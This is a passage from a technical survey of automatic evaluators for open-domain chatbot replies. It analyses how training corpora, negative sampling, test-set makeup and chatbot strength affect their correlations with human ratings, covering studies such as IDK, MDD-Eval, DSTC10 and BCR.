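Some test sets are easier than others for nearly every evaluator. All five evaluators in the first comparison did better on the *GRADE* ratings for ConvAI2 than on those for DailyDialog. The ConvAI2 set has 600 replies from four chatbots, while the DailyDialog set has 300 from two. The larger number of chatbots may give ConvAI2 a wider mix of good and bad replies, which would raise every evaluator's correlation. Rater reliability explains less of the difference, because agreement between raters was similar on the two sets. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, report it as 0.45 on ConvAI2 and 0.42 on DailyDialog.

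It is therefore fairer to compare evaluators on the same set of replies. On DailyDialog, GRADE's correlation of 0.25 was second only to that of DEB, which was also trained on DailyDialog conversations. These results are consistent with a weaker claim, that training on a dataset can help an evaluator outperform others on it. But such training isn't enough, since BERT-RUBER and USL-H were also trained on DailyDialog and had correlations of 0.13 and 0.09 there, below BLEU-4's 0.18.

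Context length also differs between datasets. When Yeh and colleagues grouped replies by context length, most reference-free evaluators did worse on longer contexts. DEB and USL-H held steady, and evaluators that use GPT-2 improved. The FED test set has nearly 12 earlier utterances per reply on average, and GRADE's correlation there was only 0.12. GRADE uses just two of those utterances, so it can't detect a conflict with anything said before them.

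Researchers can also fit an evaluator to a test set without training on its ratings, by trying several designs and keeping the one that correlates best with them. HolisticEval may be an example. It had the highest correlation of any evaluator on its own ratings, 0.76, but only 0.37 on the PredictiveEngage ratings. Both sets use single DailyDialog utterances as contexts and contain replies from recurrent networks. The correlations for GRADE, USR and DEB fell by less than 0.1 between the two sets. However, the HolisticEval raters judged coherence and the PredictiveEngage raters judged overall quality, so fitting to the test set may not explain HolisticEval's whole drop.

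### Changing only the training corpus

In *Relevance in Dialogue*, Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022) isolated the effect of the training corpus by keeping the evaluator and test sets the same. They used random negatives to fine-tune one version of a BERT evaluator on HUMOD (movie dialogue), another on TopicalChat, and a third on a 3,750-dialogue sample of TopicalChat, the same size as the HUMOD training set.

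The study that introduced the IDK evaluator also tested three other evaluators on four datasets of rated dialogue. Earlier comparisons had mixed ratings of several qualities, but this one used only relevance ratings, plus the closely related correctness ratings from FED. The table below gives the Spearman correlations for all four evaluators.

| Evaluator and training data | HUMOD | TopicalChat | DailyDialog | FED, correctness | FED, relevance | Best ÷ worst |
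|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, HUMOD | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, TopicalChat | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, TopicalChat sample | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
| IDK, HUMOD | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| IDK, TopicalChat sample | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| BERT's own next-sentence prediction | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 4.9 |

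Training the fine-tuned BERT evaluator on the matching corpus raised its correlation by only 0.03 to 0.07, while its correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.62 across test sets. The test set therefore affected its correlations far more than the training corpus did.

This probably holds only for evaluators with a pretrained network. In experiments by Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, moving to a new corpus hurt RUBER far more than it hurt the RoBERTa evaluator. RUBER has to learn much more from the dialogue corpus, so it depends more on which corpus is used.

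### One negative for every context

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz designed IDK to depend less on the dataset. It keeps BERT's weights fixed and uses logistic regression to turn the 768 numbers that BERT computes for next-sentence prediction into a score. Training needs only 3,750 unrated dialogues and uses the same negative response for every context, "i don't know."

In theory, training with "i don't know" as the only negative should teach an evaluator nothing about context. $q(r)$ is zero for every other reply, so the ideal score $p/(p+kq)$ is 1 for anything else a person might say. A flexible network could reach this ideal by memorising that one sentence.

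IDK works because its regression can learn so little. Training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. Without this penalty, the correlation on HUMOD fell from 0.58 to 0.42. When the researchers kept only the seven numbers with the largest weights and set the other 761 to zero, BERT's accuracy at next-sentence prediction did not fall noticeably on any of three text collections. BERT had already learned to represent whether one passage follows another, and a single kind of negative was apparently enough for the regression to learn how to use these numbers.

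Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz measure sensitivity to the dataset as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{highest Spearman correlation on any test set}}{\text{lowest Spearman correlation on any test set}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean equal performance everywhere. IDK's ratio of 3.9 is 37% lower than the 6.2 of the BERT evaluator fine-tuned on HUMOD, and 66% lower than the 11.6 of the version fine-tuned on the TopicalChat sample. The paper's claim that IDK reduces sensitivity by 37% to 66% comes from these two comparisons.

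The ratio depends heavily on the lowest correlation. Raising the worst result of the TopicalChat-sample version from 0.05 to 0.10 would halve its ratio, though the evaluator would still be poor on that set. A worse evaluator can also have a better ratio. IDK without the penalty has a ratio of only 3.0 (calculated from the paper's figures), mainly because its best correlation is lower.

IDK's gain on HUMOD is also less useful than it looks. HUMOD contains no chatbot replies, and pairs each context with the real next line and a random one. Telling these apart is almost exactly BERT's pretraining task, and BERT's next-sentence prediction reached 0.59 on HUMOD with no dialogue training. On the datasets with chatbot replies, IDK trained on HUMOD scored 0.08 higher on TopicalChat, 0.01 to 0.02 higher on FED, and 0.09 lower on DailyDialog than the fine-tuned evaluator trained on the same data.

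The result shows that fine-tuning on random negatives is not always worthwhile when an evaluator needs to transfer to new datasets. The researchers advise developers to collect a small set of relevance ratings in their own domain before choosing an evaluator.

### Learning from several corpora

Another approach is to train on more kinds of conversation, but simply pooling corpora did little in one experiment. In *MDD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) retrained USR, USL-H and GRADE on DailyDialog, ConvAI2, EmpatheticDialogues and TopicalChat together. The average Spearman correlation over six test sets fell from 0.36 to 0.32 for USR and from 0.39 to 0.38 for GRADE, and rose from 0.35 to 0.37 for USL-H. Even on TopicalChat, which was new to its training data, GRADE improved only from 0.22 to 0.27.

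MDD-Eval uses the same four corpora but has a trained model label the examples. Its training has three steps:

1. A "teacher", built on RoBERTa, learns from DailyDialog++ to sort replies into relevant, adversarial and random.
2. A program produces many candidate replies to contexts from all four corpora, including real, random, paraphrased, scrambled, edited and machine-generated ones. The teacher labels them, and the program discards any label to which the teacher gives a probability below 70%.
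3. A "student", also built on RoBERTa, learns from 600,000 of the labelled pairs. Its score for a reply is the probability it assigns to "relevant".

The teacher's labels can correct false negatives. The student's loss also has a term that penalises the student for changing its answer when the program slightly alters the reply, and another that trains it to predict hidden words in the new corpora.

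Four of the six test sets come from corpora the student was trained on, counting PersonaChat and ConvAI2 as one corpus. The other two, HUMOD and Twitter, are new to it.

| Test set | New to the student? | Teacher | Student | DEB | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | No | 0.501 | 0.579 | 0.486 | 0.533 |
| PersonaChat | No | 0.528 | 0.621 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| TopicalChat | No | 0.218 | 0.520 | 0.116 | 0.217 |
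| EmpatheticDialogues | No | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.395 | 0.297 |
| HUMOD | Yes | 0.383 | 0.537 | 0.649 | 0.612 |
| Twitter | Yes | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.122 |

The student's average correlation over all six sets was 0.476, compared with 0.407 for DEB, the best earlier evaluator. Most of this lead comes from TopicalChat. On the two new sets, DEB averaged 0.43 and the student 0.38. An evaluator trained partly on Twitter had the highest correlation on Twitter, 0.30.

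The two extra loss terms raised the average on the four familiar datasets from 0.46 to 0.52 but lowered it on the two new ones from 0.41 to 0.38. Results on two datasets are only weak evidence that the terms hurt performance, but they give no reason to think that the terms help on unfamiliar data.

MDD-Eval is good evidence that an evaluator can adapt to a new corpus without ratings from that corpus, but much weaker evidence that it can handle corpora the developers didn't anticipate. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues propose adding movie and Twitter conversations to the training data, which would improve results on those conversations but leave no new corpus to test on.

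### Broader pretraining

Yeh and colleagues trained both RUBER and BERT-RUBER on DailyDialog, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of pretraining. Both versions they used include the half that uses a reference.

| Test set | RUBER, Spearman | BERT-RUBER, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | −0.09 (ns) | 0.13 |
| ConvAI2 | −0.04 (ns) | 0.31 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | −0.04 (ns) | 0.15 |
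| PersonaChat | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| TopicalChat | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Twitter | 0.09 | 0.22 |

BERT-RUBER did better on all six sets, five of which come from corpora it was not trained on. Pretraining helps, though most of the correlations remain low.

The benefit of also pretraining on conversations is less certain. DEB, which was pretrained on hundreds of millions of Reddit conversations, averaged 0.407 on the six datasets used to test MDD-Eval. The MDD-Eval teacher, which was trained on the same DailyDialog++ data but not on Reddit, averaged 0.371. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining on conversations helps across domains.

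However, DEB's whole lead comes from HUMOD. Without that set, DEB averages 0.36 and the teacher 0.37. The researchers suggest that DEB does better on HUMOD because Reddit may contain talk about movies. A likelier reason is that the task in HUMOD is to tell real lines from random ones, which DEB was trained to do on Reddit. DEB also uses BERT, while the teacher uses a large version of RoBERTa. The teacher's better language model could hide some of the benefit of DEB's extra data.

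### Averaging several evaluators

If every evaluator has blind spots in different places, a combination should be more even. Yeh and colleagues tried this by averaging scores, without fitting any weights. These are Spearman correlations on the six sets with references:

| Test set | USR | DEB | Average of USR, GRADE, USL-H and DEB | Average of all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
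| PersonaChat | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| DailyDialog | 0.06 (ns) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Twitter | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mean of the six | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The combination of four evaluators avoids the worst failures of USR and DEB and has a higher mean than any of the four alone. It is still worse than DEB alone on DailyDialog, because averaging reduces the influence of the only evaluator that works on that dataset.

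Yeh and colleagues chose which evaluators to combine after seeing how they did on these datasets, so the combination's results are not quite a test of transfer. For most of the datasets, the combination also includes an evaluator trained on similar conversations. The average of all metrics is not reference-free, because it includes BLEU and other metrics that need a human reply to compare against.

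### The hidden test sets of DSTC10

The tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), a research competition, was a stricter test. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, who organised this part of the competition, gave teams 14 public rated datasets to tune their evaluators on, then ranked the evaluators on five hidden ones. They barred teams from training directly on human quality ratings, arguing that evaluators trained this way easily overfit. Nine teams entered a total of 35 evaluators in the final round.

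All teams did worse on the hidden sets than on the public ones. Team 7 dropped the most, from the best average Spearman correlation on the 14 public sets (0.52) to the lowest on the hidden sets (0.02), well below the organisers' baseline of 0.18. The second-placed team on the public sets dropped less, from about 0.39 to 0.28. The organisers don't explain Team 7's drop, but it is what one would expect from an evaluator closely fitted to the public sets.

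Two of the hidden sets differ almost only in the conversations they use. The organisers had the same eight chatbots reply to 500 contexts from PersonaChat and 500 from TopicalChat, and collected the ratings in the same way. Eight of the nine teams did better on PersonaChat, and the winning team's correlation was 0.38 there and 0.24 on TopicalChat. TopicalChat contexts tend to be much longer, and judging a reply about a fact may require knowledge that a small evaluator lacks.

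The winning entry, *MME-CRS* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), combined seven scores in five groups: fluency, relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. They trained the evaluators mostly on DailyDialog, using negative samples for fluency and relevance. The engagement evaluator was trained on human engagement scores from another corpus.

To choose the weights, they measured how well each score correlated with each human-rated quality on the public sets. If $S_k$ is the correlation of score $k$ with a quality, with negative values set to zero, its weight is

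$$w_k = \frac{S_k^{\,d}}{\sum_j S_j^{\,d}}$$

They then averaged the weights over all the public sets with ratings for that quality. A larger exponent $d$ gives more of the weight to the scores with the highest correlations. For three scores with correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when $d=1$, and 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 when $d=2$.

The average correlation on the hidden sets was 0.310 with $d=2$ and 0.276 with equal weights. The organisers' table lists the team at 0.296, close to the paper's figures for its other submissions. Choosing a separate $d$ for each quality and dataset gave only 0.296, so finer tuning on the public sets did not carry over to the hidden ones.

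The researchers also removed parts of the combination to see which ones mattered:

| Version of MME-CRS | Average Spearman correlation on hidden sets |
|---|---|
| Full combination | 0.310 |
| Without specificity | 0.310 |
| Without fluency | 0.303 |
| Without engagement | 0.301 |
| Without relevance | 0.295 |
| Without coherence of topics | 0.278 |
| Without relevance or coherence of topics | 0.111 |

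Removing both parts that compare the reply with the context eliminated nearly two-thirds of the correlation, though either part could largely replace the other. The ability to check whether a reply fits the context, which is mainly what negative samples teach, carried over to the hidden sets and accounted for most of the result. Even so, a correlation of 0.31 from the best of nine teams is modest. The evaluator in *LLM-Eval* (2023), which prompts a large language model, later outperformed the best DSTC10 team across the hidden sets.

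### Other languages and recent tests

Nearly all of these results are for English. The goal of the next edition of the challenge was a single evaluator that works in English, Spanish and Chinese. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a hidden test set of 4,839 rated turns. Only 388 of these are in Spanish, and they are translations of English conversations, so they test whether an evaluator can handle text translated from English. Such a test is easier to arrange than one on conversations between Spanish speakers, but it may miss differences in how they talk.

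The organisers also provided machine-translated versions of 18 human dialogue corpora, about 393,000 conversations, as training data. One of the four teams found that adding more translated text affected its models' performance, and kept only the translations with the best estimated quality. Its entry combined next-sentence models in several languages with ratings from ChatGPT, so it was not purely an evaluator trained on negatives.

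Few later tests exist, and they are only indirectly relevant to these evaluators. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes the twelfth challenge, which has 185 conversations for development and 120 for testing. The chatbots include versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Raters judged whole conversations on up to ten qualities, so an evaluator that scores single replies would first have to combine its scores across each conversation, as MAUDE does by averaging them.

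*BoK* (2025) used several of the older test sets to test an evaluator based on a chatbot's own training loss, including how well the chatbot predicts a reply's keywords. The evaluator was about as good as leading evaluators on two sets of DailyDialog replies and on FED, but weaker on PersonaChat and ConvAI2. GRADE and USR show nearly the reverse pattern on the *GRADE* ratings, with much higher correlations on ConvAI2 than on DailyDialog, so a test set that is easy for one type of evaluator can evidently be hard for another.

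## Transfer to chatbots the evaluator has not seen

Unlike a new corpus, which changes what the conversations are about, a new chatbot changes the kinds of errors in the replies, even when the conversations stay the same. An evaluator trained with random negatives has been trained on only one kind of bad reply, a fluent human sentence taken from the wrong conversation. Weak chatbots also produce off-topic replies, but better ones mostly fail in other ways. If John suggests a movie, a chatbot's reply might be vague ("That could be nice, or maybe not"), repetitive ("A movie is good, a movie is good"), self-contradictory ("I'd love to, I never watch movies") or factually wrong ("Great, Alan Turing directed the new one"). All four replies are on topic, so checking the topic would not catch them.

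Every chatbot is new to an evaluator trained with negative sampling, because the training data contain no chatbot replies. The evaluator's scores should be most reliable for chatbots whose mistakes resemble the random lines used as negative examples.

### Different chatbots, same corpus

Yeh and colleagues tested the same version of USR on three sets of rated DailyDialog replies. Its correlation with the ratings was near zero on one set and about 0.64 on the other two. USR's training therefore can't explain the difference, but the test sets differ in several ways.

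| | GRADE set | HolisticEval set | PredictiveEngage set |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, Spearman | 0.057 (ns) | 0.645 | 0.640 |
| Rated replies | 300 | 200 | 600 |
| Source of the replies | Two Transformer chatbots, one retrieving and one generating | One recurrent network | One recurrent network (300) and people (300) |
| Context | Two utterances | One utterance | One utterance |
| Rated quality | Coherence | Coherence | Overall quality |

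Transformers, the newer kind of network on which BERT is also based, tend to give better replies than recurrent networks. Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (*Predictive Engagement*, 2019) describe most of their recurrent network's replies as completely off-topic. Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues (*Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, 2020) deliberately varied the quality of replies by having their chatbot pick each word from its 1, 10 or 100 most likely candidates. The replies ranged widely, from safe to strange.

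The quality being rated can't fully explain the differences in USR's performance, because raters judged coherence both where USR did worst and where it did best. The human replies can't fully explain them either, because the HolisticEval set has none. Both easy sets use a weak chatbot, which fits the idea that USR mainly detects crude mistakes. But both also have short contexts, and three different teams collected the ratings, so the comparison doesn't prove that the chatbots made the difference.

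*GRADE* contains a cleaner test. Its researchers collected coherence ratings in the same way for four chatbots on ConvAI2. Two of them, BERT-Ranker and DialoGPT, were among the best of their time and gave more human-like replies than the other two. These are the Spearman correlations for each chatbot's replies:

| Chatbot | How it replies | GRADE | BERT-RUBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-Ranker | Retrieves | 0.558 | 0.274 |
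| Transformer-Generator | Generates | 0.617 | 0.173 |
| BERT-Ranker | Retrieves | 0.425 | 0.111 (ns) |
| DialoGPT | Generates | 0.485 | 0.085 (ns) |

Both evaluators did worse on the stronger chatbots. With about 150 replies per chatbot, any single drop could be due to chance, but performance dropped in all four comparisons. GRADE still kept most of its correlation on these chatbots, which were among the better ones of 2019. BERT-RUBER's correlation was already low on the weaker chatbots.

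### Retrieved and generated replies

When a retrieval chatbot fails, the result is a human sentence in the wrong place, much like a random negative. Evaluators trained on such negatives should therefore do better on retrieved replies than on generated ones. Yeh and colleagues split their results by type of chatbot, with these Spearman correlations:

| Evaluator | Generated replies | Retrieved replies |
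|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.149 | 0.415 |
| GRADE | 0.314 | 0.428 |
| DEB | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| USL-H | 0.161 | 0.330 |
| BERT-RUBER | 0.159 | 0.208 |
| PONE | 0.236 | 0.192 |
| MAUDE | 0.161 | 0.031 (ns) |

Five of the seven evaluators fit the prediction, and USR fits it best. The two exceptions, PONE and MAUDE, both use machine-generated replies in training. That may be a coincidence, and it wouldn't explain why MAUDE does so badly on retrieved replies.

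The per-chatbot results in *GRADE* are harder to reconcile with the prediction. On ConvAI2, GRADE did better on the generative chatbot than on the retrieval chatbot in both the weaker and the stronger pair. It also did better on the generative chatbot on DailyDialog (0.368 against 0.187), and did better on the retrieval chatbot only on EmpatheticDialogues (0.338 against 0.223). Yeh and colleagues give one figure per chatbot type across several corpora, and the chatbots they describe as retrieval models all come from the GRADE datasets. Their two groups therefore probably differ in corpus as well as chatbot type, and the corpora may account for some of the gap.

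### When most replies are good

An evaluator that can tell good chatbots from bad ones may still be unable to rank the good ones. Here are eight invented replies, four from a strong chatbot and four from a weak one.

| Chatbot | Human rating | Rank | Evaluator score | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.8 | 1 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | 4.6 | 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 4 |
| Strong | 4.3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 4 |
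| Strong | 4.1 | 4 | 0.90 | 3 | 1 |
| Weak | 2.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 6 | 1 |
| Weak | 1.9 | 6 | 0.12 | 8 | 4 |
| Weak | 1.5 | 7 | 0.31 | 5 | 4 |
| Weak | 1.2 | 8 | 0.18 | 7 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation is $1 - 120/504 = 0.76$ over all eight replies, but $1 - 60/60 = 0$ over the strong chatbot's four. A developer who trusted the evaluator because of the 0.76 would do no better than chance when using it to choose between two strong chatbots.

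Statisticians call this range restriction: a correlation falls when the sample covers only a narrow part of the scale. Suppose the evaluator's errors keep the same size while the standard deviation of the human ratings shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its old value. If the scores otherwise rise in a straight line with the ratings, a Pearson correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

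Halving the spread of the ratings lowers a correlation of 0.60 to 0.35.

The ratings in *Predictive Engagement* show something similar with real data. Ghazarian and colleagues tested the half of BERT-RUBER that needs no reference on the recurrent network's replies, on human replies to the same contexts, and on both together. They also tested a classifier trained on human judgements of how engaging a conversation or reply is. These are Spearman correlations with overall quality:

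| Replies | BERT-RUBER, without the reference | Engagement classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 300 from people | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| All 600 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

BERT-RUBER's correlation is highest on the mixture because distinguishing human replies from mostly nonsensical ones raises it. It is nearly useless among the human replies because it gives most of them very high scores. Range restriction can't be the only reason, because the ratings of the human replies varied enough for the engagement classifier to predict them fairly well. Once nearly every reply fits its context, raters prefer one to another for other reasons, and evaluators learn little about those reasons from random negatives.

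The FED test set has stronger chatbots. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, collected ratings for three replies from each of 124 conversations. Of these conversations, 40 were with Google's chatbot Meena, 44 with the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 with another person. The average overall rating out of 5 was 4.19 for Meena, 3.81 for Mitsuku and 3.85 for people. Relevance averaged at least 2.74 out of 3 for all three, so clearly irrelevant replies must have been rare.

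On these replies, Yeh and colleagues measured Spearman correlations of 0.12 for both USR and GRADE, 0.19 for both DEB and USL-H, and −0.09 (not significant) for MAUDE. Disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain these low correlations, because one rater's overall ratings correlated at 0.82 with the average of the others, although Mehri and Eskenazi had removed outlying ratings first.

Range restriction probably contributes, but it can't easily account for the whole drop. GRADE's Pearson correlation was 0.60 on the PredictiveEngage set and 0.13 on FED. By the formula above, range restriction alone would cause that drop only if the FED ratings had less than a fifth of the spread of the PredictiveEngage ratings, which seems implausible on the same five-point scale. FED's long contexts are another likely cause. The best evaluator on FED was DynaEval, with 0.32. It also learns from negatives,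 but they are whole damaged conversations, and it models how all the utterances depend on each other. However, DEB and USL-H, whose results don't drop on longer contexts, reached only 0.19 on FED, so context length is probably not the whole explanation either.

### Ranking whole chatbots

Developers often care more about which chatbot is better than about single replies, and system-level correlations tend to look much stronger. Many are calculated from only four or five chatbots. Four chatbots can be ranked in 24 ways, so an evaluator that scores at random has a 1 in 24 chance of a perfect Spearman correlation and a 1 in 6 chance of at least 0.8. If all 23 metrics in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues scored at random, about one would still be expected to rank any given set of four chatbots perfectly.

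Their results are much less consistent on the two sets with more chatbots:

| Evaluator | PersonaChat (4 chatbots) | ConvAI2 (4) | TopicalChat (5) | Twitter | DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GRADE | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.61 | −0.48 |
| DEB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| USL-H | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Yeh and colleagues count 11 chatbots in the Twitter set and 20 in DSTC9, but their significance tests are consistent with 20 in the Twitter set and 11 in DSTC9. Either way, USR ranked two groups of four chatbots perfectly, but its correlations on the larger groups were not significant. The larger groups differ from the small ones in more than size. DSTC9, for example, consists of long conversations between users and chatbots, and raters judged each conversation as a whole. USL-H did well on DSTC9, so an evaluator can rank many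 chatbots well.

One very bad system can also inflate a system-level correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) studied this in machine translation, where competitions supply human ratings for many systems. For English to German, the reference-free metric YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings over 22 systems. When two outlier systems were removed, its correlation fell to −0.01, and BLEU's fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

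Earlier work had found that translation metrics correlated less well with human judgements when only the best systems were compared. Mathur and colleagues checked this with groups of a fixed size, moving from the worst systems to the best, and found no consistent trend. Correlations were unstable in small groups. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgements on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1, even though the two groups share three systems.

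*How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of small groups of chatbots by introducing MMSMR, which contains replies from 1,750 Transformer chatbots trained with different settings and from six openly available models, including Vicuna and Koala. The researchers found that automatic metrics correlated with each other much more weakly among the top-scoring systems than among all systems, but they left human ratings to future work. Most of the metrics they discuss, such as METEOR and BERTScore, need a reference. USL-H is the main one trained partly on negatives, and it correlated poorly with the others.

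Part of the drop also follows from how Khayrallah and colleagues chose the top systems. They included any system in the top 1% on at least one metric. With this rule, even two unrelated metrics would look opposed among the chosen systems, because any system not in the top 1% on one must be in the top 1% on the other. A simpler figure avoids this problem. On one of the test sets, 48% of systems were in the top tenth on at least one metric, whereas perfect agreement would give 10%. The metrics disagree about which systems are best, so they can't all match human judgements, but the study doesn't show which are wrong.

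*ComperDial* (2024) allows a better test because it has human scores for 10,395 replies from 99 chatbots entered in a competition. It also has ratings of whole conversations, which matter because the chatbot with the best single replies may not be the best to talk to. In FED, raters scored Meena's single replies higher than people's, but scored its whole conversations lower (4.11 versus 4.60).

### Chatbots from 2023 onwards

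The mistakes that random negatives imitate have become less common. Mehri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that early chatbots struggled with fluency and relevance, and that evaluation of newer ones would probably have to focus on long-term coherence and common sense. *Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of dialogues written by a language model, confirms this, finding that most replies were fluent and that the remaining faults included problems with coherence and common sense. It also calls FED's chatbots "arguably obsolete". *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) calls for more human ratings of replies from current language models, because the usual test sets still emphasise fluency and relevance.

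Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *CausalScore*, tested three older evaluators on somewhat newer chatbots. The evaluators were GRADE; DEAM, a classifier trained on conversations with damaged meaning; and DEnsity, which measures how typical a reply is in the feature space of a trained classifier. They fine-tuned all three on the corpora used for testing, which should have helped. The replies came from people, two versions of the chatbot Blenderbot, and the 2023 language model Alpaca. Annotators compared every pair of replies for 100 contexts from each of three corpora, and each reply earned points for the comparisons it won.

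GRADE's Spearman correlations with these points were between −0.01 and 0.05 for both relevance and overall quality. DEAM and DEnsity reached at most 0.11, and no result for the three evaluators was significant. The points depend on the other replies to the same context, which disadvantages evaluators that give absolute scores. Feng and colleagues removed this disadvantage by comparing the difference between two replies' scores with the annotators' choice between them. GRADE's correlations for relevance were still only 0.03 to 0.05.

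One example shows how little the scores can differ. A man looking for a flat asks about the rent. The human reply gave the price and earned 9 points for relevance, while one chatbot's reply, "It looks nice. Would you like to see it?", earned 2. DEAM scored both at 0.996. It gave 0.995 to Alpaca's reply, which set the rent at $6,487,258.

These results are worse than any of GRADE's earlier ones on small talk, but the test may be unusually hard. ChatGPT's and GPT-4's ratings of the same replies also had no significant correlation with the points. CausalScore, the evaluator that Feng and colleagues propose, reached correlations of 0.31 to 0.34 for relevance, so the annotators' choices were at least partly predictable. It had the advantage of training on dialogues from the same three corpora, in which people had marked the earlier utterances that prompted each reply.

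## Where scores and human ratings part

Negative sampling trains an evaluator with only two labels, right and wrong, but many chatbot replies fall somewhere in between. If someone asks "How about my new car?", the answer "Congratulations!" is a little odd, and most people would probably rate it somewhere in the middle. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Better Correlation and Robustness* to explain why evaluators are bad at scoring such replies.

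Most random negatives are so easy to reject that a network can classify them correctly with extreme scores, and it then gives extreme scores to new replies as well. An ideal classifier would instead give middling scores to replies that are about as common among negatives as among real replies. Yuan and colleagues tried four common losses, including cross-entropy and the triplet loss, and all four left the scores bunched at the extremes.

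A BERT evaluator trained on DailyDialog agreed less with human ratings on medium-quality replies than on clearly good or bad ones. On the five hidden sets from DSTC10, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.125 for replies rated in the top and bottom quarters and 0.073 for those in the middle half.

Range restriction could produce such a difference, depending on how the first figure was calculated. If the top and bottom quarters were pooled, their ranks would be 2.6 times as spread out as those of the middle half, and even an evaluator that was equally accurate everywhere would show a larger drop than the one observed. If each quarter was correlated separately and the results averaged, each would have only half the spread of the middle, and the low figure for medium replies would be a real weakness. The second method is more likely, because pooled extremes should give a higher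 correlation than the 0.261 the evaluator achieved over all replies.

### How BCR fills the middle

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, BCR (Better Correlation and Robustness), changes the training in three ways:

1. It adds examples of medium quality, which replace 20% of the training data. To make a negative, the program swaps the real reply for an earlier line of the same conversation, which is on topic but usually doesn't answer. To make a positive, it keeps the real reply and the line just before it, but disrupts the order of the earlier lines.
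2. It softens the labels of these new examples. Each label mixes the usual $y$ of 1 or 0 with the evaluator's own current score $s$, as $0.8y + 0.2s$.
3. It adapts the loss to the scores. If $e$ is the distance between score and label, the loss is $e^3 + \beta e^7$. After each pass through the training data, the program estimates how the scores are distributed. If more than 60% of them lie outside the range from 0.25 to 0.75, it multiplies $\beta$ by 10, and otherwise it divides $\beta$ by 10.

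The soft labels stay close to 0 or 1, since a negative's label can't rise above 0.2 and a positive's can't fall below 0.8. Five dialogue researchers ranked BCR's new examples against those of two earlier methods, with 1 as the best rank. BCR's positives averaged 1.8 and its negatives 3.3, compared with 1.3 for PONE's positives and 3.6 for GRADE's negatives. BCR's examples are closer to the middle than the earlier ones, but they still form two separate groups.

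A short calculation shows why a higher power in the loss brings scores in from the extremes. Suppose that training labels a certain kind of reply as right with probability $\pi$. With power $p$, the average loss is $\pi(1-s)^p + (1-\pi)s^p$, which is lowest when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

For $\pi = 0.99$, the best score is 0.99 with $p=2$, 0.91 with $p=3$ and 0.68 with $p=7$. The score always rises with $\pi$, so a higher power changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. The same is true of the sum of two powers that BCR uses. So for an ideally trained evaluator, the new loss would not change the Spearman correlation with human ratings.

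BCR raised the BERT evaluator's average Spearman correlation over 17 test sets from 0.323 to 0.415, with a gain on every set. Leading earlier evaluators averaged 0.373 according to their own papers, with a different evaluator used for each group of sets. The 17 sets overlap because one is an average over the DSTC10 sets, five of which also appear separately. The largest gain, from 0.197 to 0.487, was measured on only 150 replies.

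Most of the improvement came from the new examples, as expected from the calculation. On DSTC10, the original evaluator's correlation was 0.255. It rose to 0.261 with the new loss alone and to 0.316 with the new examples as well. Without the soft labels, it was still 0.310. The new examples raised the correlation from 0.073 to 0.131 on medium replies and from 0.125 to 0.163 on the others.

### Do even scores make an evaluator robust?

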